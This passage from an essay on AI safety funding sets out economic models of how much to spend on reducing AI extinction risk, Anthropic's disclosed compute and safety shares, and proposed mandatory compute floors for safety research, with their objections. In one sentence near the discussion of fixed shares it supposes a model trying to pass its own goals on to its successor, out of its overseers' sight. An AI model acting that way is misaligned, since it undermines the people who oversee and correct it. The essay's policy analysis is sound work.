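Neither the one-third call nor OpenAI's pledge came with a calculation of how much spending would be worthwhile. Stanford economist Charles Jones attempted one in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP (a year's national output) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. But many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, and US agencies routinely value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value,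 avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the GDP per person of $85,000.

That is the value of removing the whole risk, and spending may remove only part of it. Jones therefore imagines a typical person who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on mitigation *x*. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, AI either causes extinction or doesn't, with a probability δ that falls as *x* rises. The person should keep spending until another dollar of mitigation is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to mitigation, this condition becomes

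*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

Here *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the elasticity of the risk with respect to spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

For a first estimate Jones takes what he considers cautious values. He sets η at 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. With a $10 million life and yearly consumption of $56,000, *v* is about 180. The result is

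0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

and *s* is almost the same, about 1.8% of GDP or $1,500 per American per year.

Rearranged, the condition also supplies the figure that Principle 21 lacks, the amount to spend per dollar of expected loss. That amount is η.

In the full model's baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, much more than 1.8%. The extinction risk is 1% without mitigation, and spending can remove at most half of it. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of this removable part, and spending another year's GDP would eliminate half of what was left. The ten years of spending add up to 1.58 years' worth of GDP, which eliminates two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

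Most of the difference between 1.8% and 15.8% comes from η, which is 0.275 at the baseline optimum, more than 27 times its value in the rough estimate. The other two terms fall, the risk because mitigation has reduced it and the value of life mainly because people will have fewer years left when the danger arrives. The higher figure therefore comes from a more optimistic view of how much spending can reduce the risk.

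Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a good deal:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
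| Danger arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

The justified budget rises from 7.2% to 15.8% as mitigation improves from poor to middling, then falls to 12.5% when mitigation becomes very good, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible mitigation.

If mitigation is poor enough, the best budget is zero. To a close approximation this happens when

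ξ × *T* × *W* < 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, comfortably above the line. Make mitigation five times less effective and the product drops to 0.6, at which point even the first dollar would be better spent on something else.

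Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The extinction risk, for example, ranged from zero to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of runs with a best share of zero fell to 12.8%. The higher range is plausible, since Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

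The 33.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that mitigation is a waste of money. Each run finds the best share for somebody who knows the true values. The average of those shares, 8.1%, may not be the best budget for a government as uncertain as Jones. The runs still support the more modest conclusion that if money can reduce the risk reasonably well, even people who care nothing for future generations should be willing to spend a lot on reducing it.

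Jones has to assume how effective spending is, because no experiment or historical record shows whether or by how much an extra billion dollars lowers the chance that AI causes extinction. He does show how much depends on that number. The home-insurance argument of 2015 also lacked this evidence.

His percentages also cover far more than research. As under Principle 21, the spending can go to anything that lowers the risk, and in the Covid comparison the "spending" was mostly economic activity that people gave up. The model doesn't separate research from other spending, so Jones's paper doesn't support devoting 8.1% of GDP to safety laboratories. It doesn't support a particular share of AI investment either, because investment doesn't appear in the equations.

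Jones brings up research funding only at the end. He notes that AI companies impose risks on everyone else, so the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and use the revenue to fund safety research. Such a tax would make payment compulsory and tie it to the compute that companies buy. Neither Principle 2 nor OpenAI's pledge did both. Jones doesn't propose a rate. To set one, a government would need to know how much of the mitigation budget should go to research and how much the tax would slow chip purchases. That slowdown might itself reduce the risk, or it might merely delay the benefits of AI.

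## Required shares of compute, and what is spent in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a reliable total of annual spending on safety research by foundations, governments and companies. In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, mapped nearly $3 billion of funding, but the map mixes yearly spending with multi-year totals and projections. Dividing that figure by one year's investment in AI would give a meaningless percentage.

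The investment figures can also be misread, because some, like the two below for Anthropic, are total commitments rather than a year's spending. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing reveals $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) apparently counts more kinds of contract and puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

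The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, takes a more useful figure from the filing, the $5.56 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. At that rate the company spends as much as all of FLI's 2025 grants, $26.7 million, in under eleven hours. The 2015 round of about $7 million, most of it Musk's, would cover less than three hours. The gap is also widening. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so a donor would have to quadruple its grants every year to keep pace with Anthropic.

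### What companies disclose

Companies probably spend far more on safety than the grants provide, but they disclose little about it. The best figure is Anthropic's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026.

Gan calculates from the filing that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. If all of that were research, safety work would take a little over 4% of the company's total compute. That is very roughly $240 million in the second quarter, nine times FLI's grants for all of 2025. The true figure may well be lower, because the 73% includes serving free users and other internal work.

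The 6% figure is rough. It covers a single week, and Anthropic's staff labelled the workloads on a best-effort basis. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also cautions that the share doesn't measure its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. The company has no accounts against which to check the figure. In passages of the filing that Gan quotes, it describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

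Outsiders can't work out safety's share from financial data. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies covered research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but didn't list safety separately. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to infer the share from what companies publish, which has the weaknesses of any count of papers. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September post from Anthropic that is the source of the 6% figure, says the company plans to let independent evaluators work inside it and monitor such measures, which would be an improvement.

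The US government has not required more. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, with independent auditors to assess the controls. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

### Why a company might spend too little

By a standard economic argument, private companies will underfund this research because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a study costs $10 million and lowers the expected damage from AI accidents by $100 million. If the company that pays for it would have borne only 5% of that damage, the study is worth $5 million to the company, so it will decline to fund it, even though the total benefit is ten times the cost. Publishing the result makes the study even less attractive to the company, because its rivals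 get the same protection for free.

The argument is weaker for some kinds of safety research than for others. Customers pay for models that follow instructions and don't leak their data, so a company can recover the cost of that work through sales. The shortfall should be largest where the people protected are not customers, as with research on keeping very capable systems under human control. The argument supports a subsidy, a tax such as the one Jones discussed, or a legal minimum, but it doesn't establish how large any of these should be.

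Competition adds to the problem. Anthropic says in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, yet it keeps much of that compute for research. Gan infers that Anthropic values the research more than the revenue it could earn from the same chips, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. A regulator who also considered the risk to everyone else would value faster capabilities research less.

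### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, which build the most advanced models, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a plan for the United States alone. One option in the plan would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research.

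This is much stricter than the call by Bengio and colleagues for a third of research budgets, since safety would take five-sixths of all research compute under the 70/25/5 split. Unlike that call, the split mainly aims to slow capabilities research, and the 70% alone would do that. The required minimum share for safety research directs some of the freed chips to useful work. Companies could meet it by donating compute to outside non-profits, and they would still earn revenue from the 70%. To stop them from pursuing capabilities research through their customers, the AI Futures Project would have them agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check how they used their chips.

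The hard part is deciding what counts as safety research. A method for catching a model's mistakes helps people supervise it, but can also provide corrections for training a more capable successor. Most research will probably serve both purposes, and the company will know far more about it than the regulator. The proposal would therefore have auditors check that a company had published the work, so they would not have to decide whether it was about safety.

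Requiring publication removes much of the incentive to pass off capabilities research as safety research. Suppose $10 million of compute produces a training trick that is worth $30 million to a company as long as its rivals lack it. If the company must publish the trick, it still pays the $10 million, but every competitor benefits and most of the advantage disappears. The company would do better to run such experiments on its 5%, where it can keep secrets. But the requirement gives nobody a reason to do *good* safety research, since a company could fill its quota with large, dull experiments and publish them all.

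Publishing everything would also have a cost. If a company had to release all the code, its researchers might avoid testing their ideas on its best models for fear of leaking how those models work, and the safety research would become less relevant. The AI Futures Project is unsure how to strike the balance and suggests working up to it:

1. Start the floor at about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities.
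2. Require them to publish all results, and all code apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture.
3. Let researchers ask auditors for further redactions, provided that any advance in capabilities still comes out.
4. Adjust the rules until they yield safety progress without too much capabilities progress, then raise the floor to something like 25%.

If Anthropic's safety work does take about 4% of its compute, the company would need few extra chips to meet the first step, and the new burden would be publication.

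Safety research would still advance capabilities somewhat as a side effect, known as capability spillover. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the 25% of compute allocated to safety advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. That raises the effective allocation to capabilities from 5% to 10%.

The project also raises a more basic objection to fixed shares. Most of the extra time they provide comes while AI is still relatively weak, but time is most valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help with the safety work. Fixed shares also don't respond to what a company finds. If its staff catch a model trying to pass on its own goals to its successor, they should withdraw the model, but the company could meet its quotas without doing so. The project would ideally prefer a limit on risk itself, with independent assessors holding each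 company to perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. But while everyone can see whether a 25% rule is the same for all companies, risk assessments depend on judgement, so companies could lobby the assessors and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

Even counting chips is difficult. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) define capabilities research and propose that companies log every workload with the chip-hours it used. They conclude that the basic method could not withstand companies determined to cheat, but that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 5% that the August proposal, which Dean also worked on, allows for capabilities. It would matter less in their own example, which cuts the capabilities share from 66% to 20%.

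### Who should give up the compute

More compute for safety means less for something else. Gan asks whether customers or capabilities research should give it up. In his model the shares for capabilities (*x*), safety (*s*) and customers (*i*) must sum to one:

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

They start at 50%, 5% and 45%. At that allocation the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Its pace is

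pace = φ × √(*x* × *K*),

where *K* is its total compute and φ is the research productivity of its current best model. Because of the square root, halving *x* from 50% to 25% doesn't halve the pace. It multiplies it by √½, or about 0.71. At a steady 71% of the original pace, the 18 months would become 25.5. In the model they become only 22.1, because the company's compute doubles every six months and the slower company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

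Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. Taking compute for it from customers reduces their service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. If the compute comes from capabilities research instead, progress slows and safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each advance, although people also spend more time living with models that are already dangerous. On balance, a percentage point of compute taken from capabilities research removes 25% more risk than one taken from customers.

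It can also cost customers more. They wait longer for better models, and for the day when capabilities research ends and frees its chips. How much that second delay matters depends on how many of the freed chips customers can use. Gan compares two cases:

| Share of compute customers can use afterwards | Risk removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | The same, if capabilities research pays |
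|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The break-even point is 63.5%. If customers could use more than that once capabilities research ends, taking the compute from them reduces risk with less sacrifice than taking it from capabilities research. Below 63.5%, the reverse is true.

The threshold can fall to 43% or rise above 100% if customers value extra service less steeply or more steeply than the baseline assumes. If it rises above 100%, capabilities research is always the cheaper source. Capabilities research is also always the cheaper source if it starts with more than 64% of compute, a figure that is close to the baseline threshold but separate from it. Gan applies this 64% cutoff to Anthropic's figure of at least 73% and concludes that the company should slow its capabilities research, though he concedes that its true research share could be below 64%.

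In the model's main result, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if one starts with the lower figure. Customers lose about two months' worth of service. Safety research gets more than a third of compute at first and drops back to 5% by the halfway point in capabilities, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk from all later development. A constant safety share that took the same amount of service from customers would be 14.8% of compute and would lower the probability only from 75% to 58%.

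The 75% comes from an example that the AI Futures Project made up to illustrate its risk limit, and none of these percentages is an estimate of the real danger. Like Jones, Gan has to assume how effective safety research is. He sets its effectiveness so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to 40%, another number from the same example. In a pessimistic variant, where safety research is weak, transfers poorly to stronger models and also advances capabilities, the risk stays at about 98%.

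### The case against mandatory shares

Companies would object first to what they would lose. The 70/25/5 split gives customers more compute than Gan's starting point does, so the main loss would be future models, which matter a great deal to investors. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. It won't slow down alone, but a law that bound every American company would hold its domestic rivals to the same requirement.

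An American requirement would not bind China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months, but thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. Slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese companies too, and the United States could speed up again if China came close. The United States would also have time to improve security, without which China might steal the better models.

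That reply depends on the length of the delay. With the project's 5% for capabilities, Gan's formula gives 32% of the original pace, and the 18 months become about 33. That 15-month delay is longer than the year China would supposedly need. With the assumed spillover, the effective share for capabilities is 10% and the delay is about ten months, just under a year. So the plan may stay ahead of China only if some of its safety compute also advances capabilities. The government could relax the shares before the year was up.

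Another objection is that companies would relabel other research to meet the requirement, which is already a worry with FLI's small grants. Making them publish the work would be a good way to deter hidden capabilities research but a poor way to prevent padding, because someone would still have to judge whether the published work was useful. A company might also want to count its routine monitoring, as OpenAI's broad reading of its 20% pledge would allow.

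Finally, safety research may not be limited by compute. Anthropic's caveat about the 6% suggests this, and so does Gan's baseline. In that baseline, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If good ideas and experienced researchers are scarce, a 25% floor could leave many chips underused. However, OpenAI's superalignment team did run short of compute, and some research agendas need large amounts of it.

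The balance will shift as AI takes over more of the research, because chips can then substitute for researchers. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, IT之家 reports. The AI Futures Project is confident about strict limits only from around when AI fully automates programming, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Before then, it recommends a trial with a minimum safety share of 5% to 20%, partly to work out what companies should have to publish.
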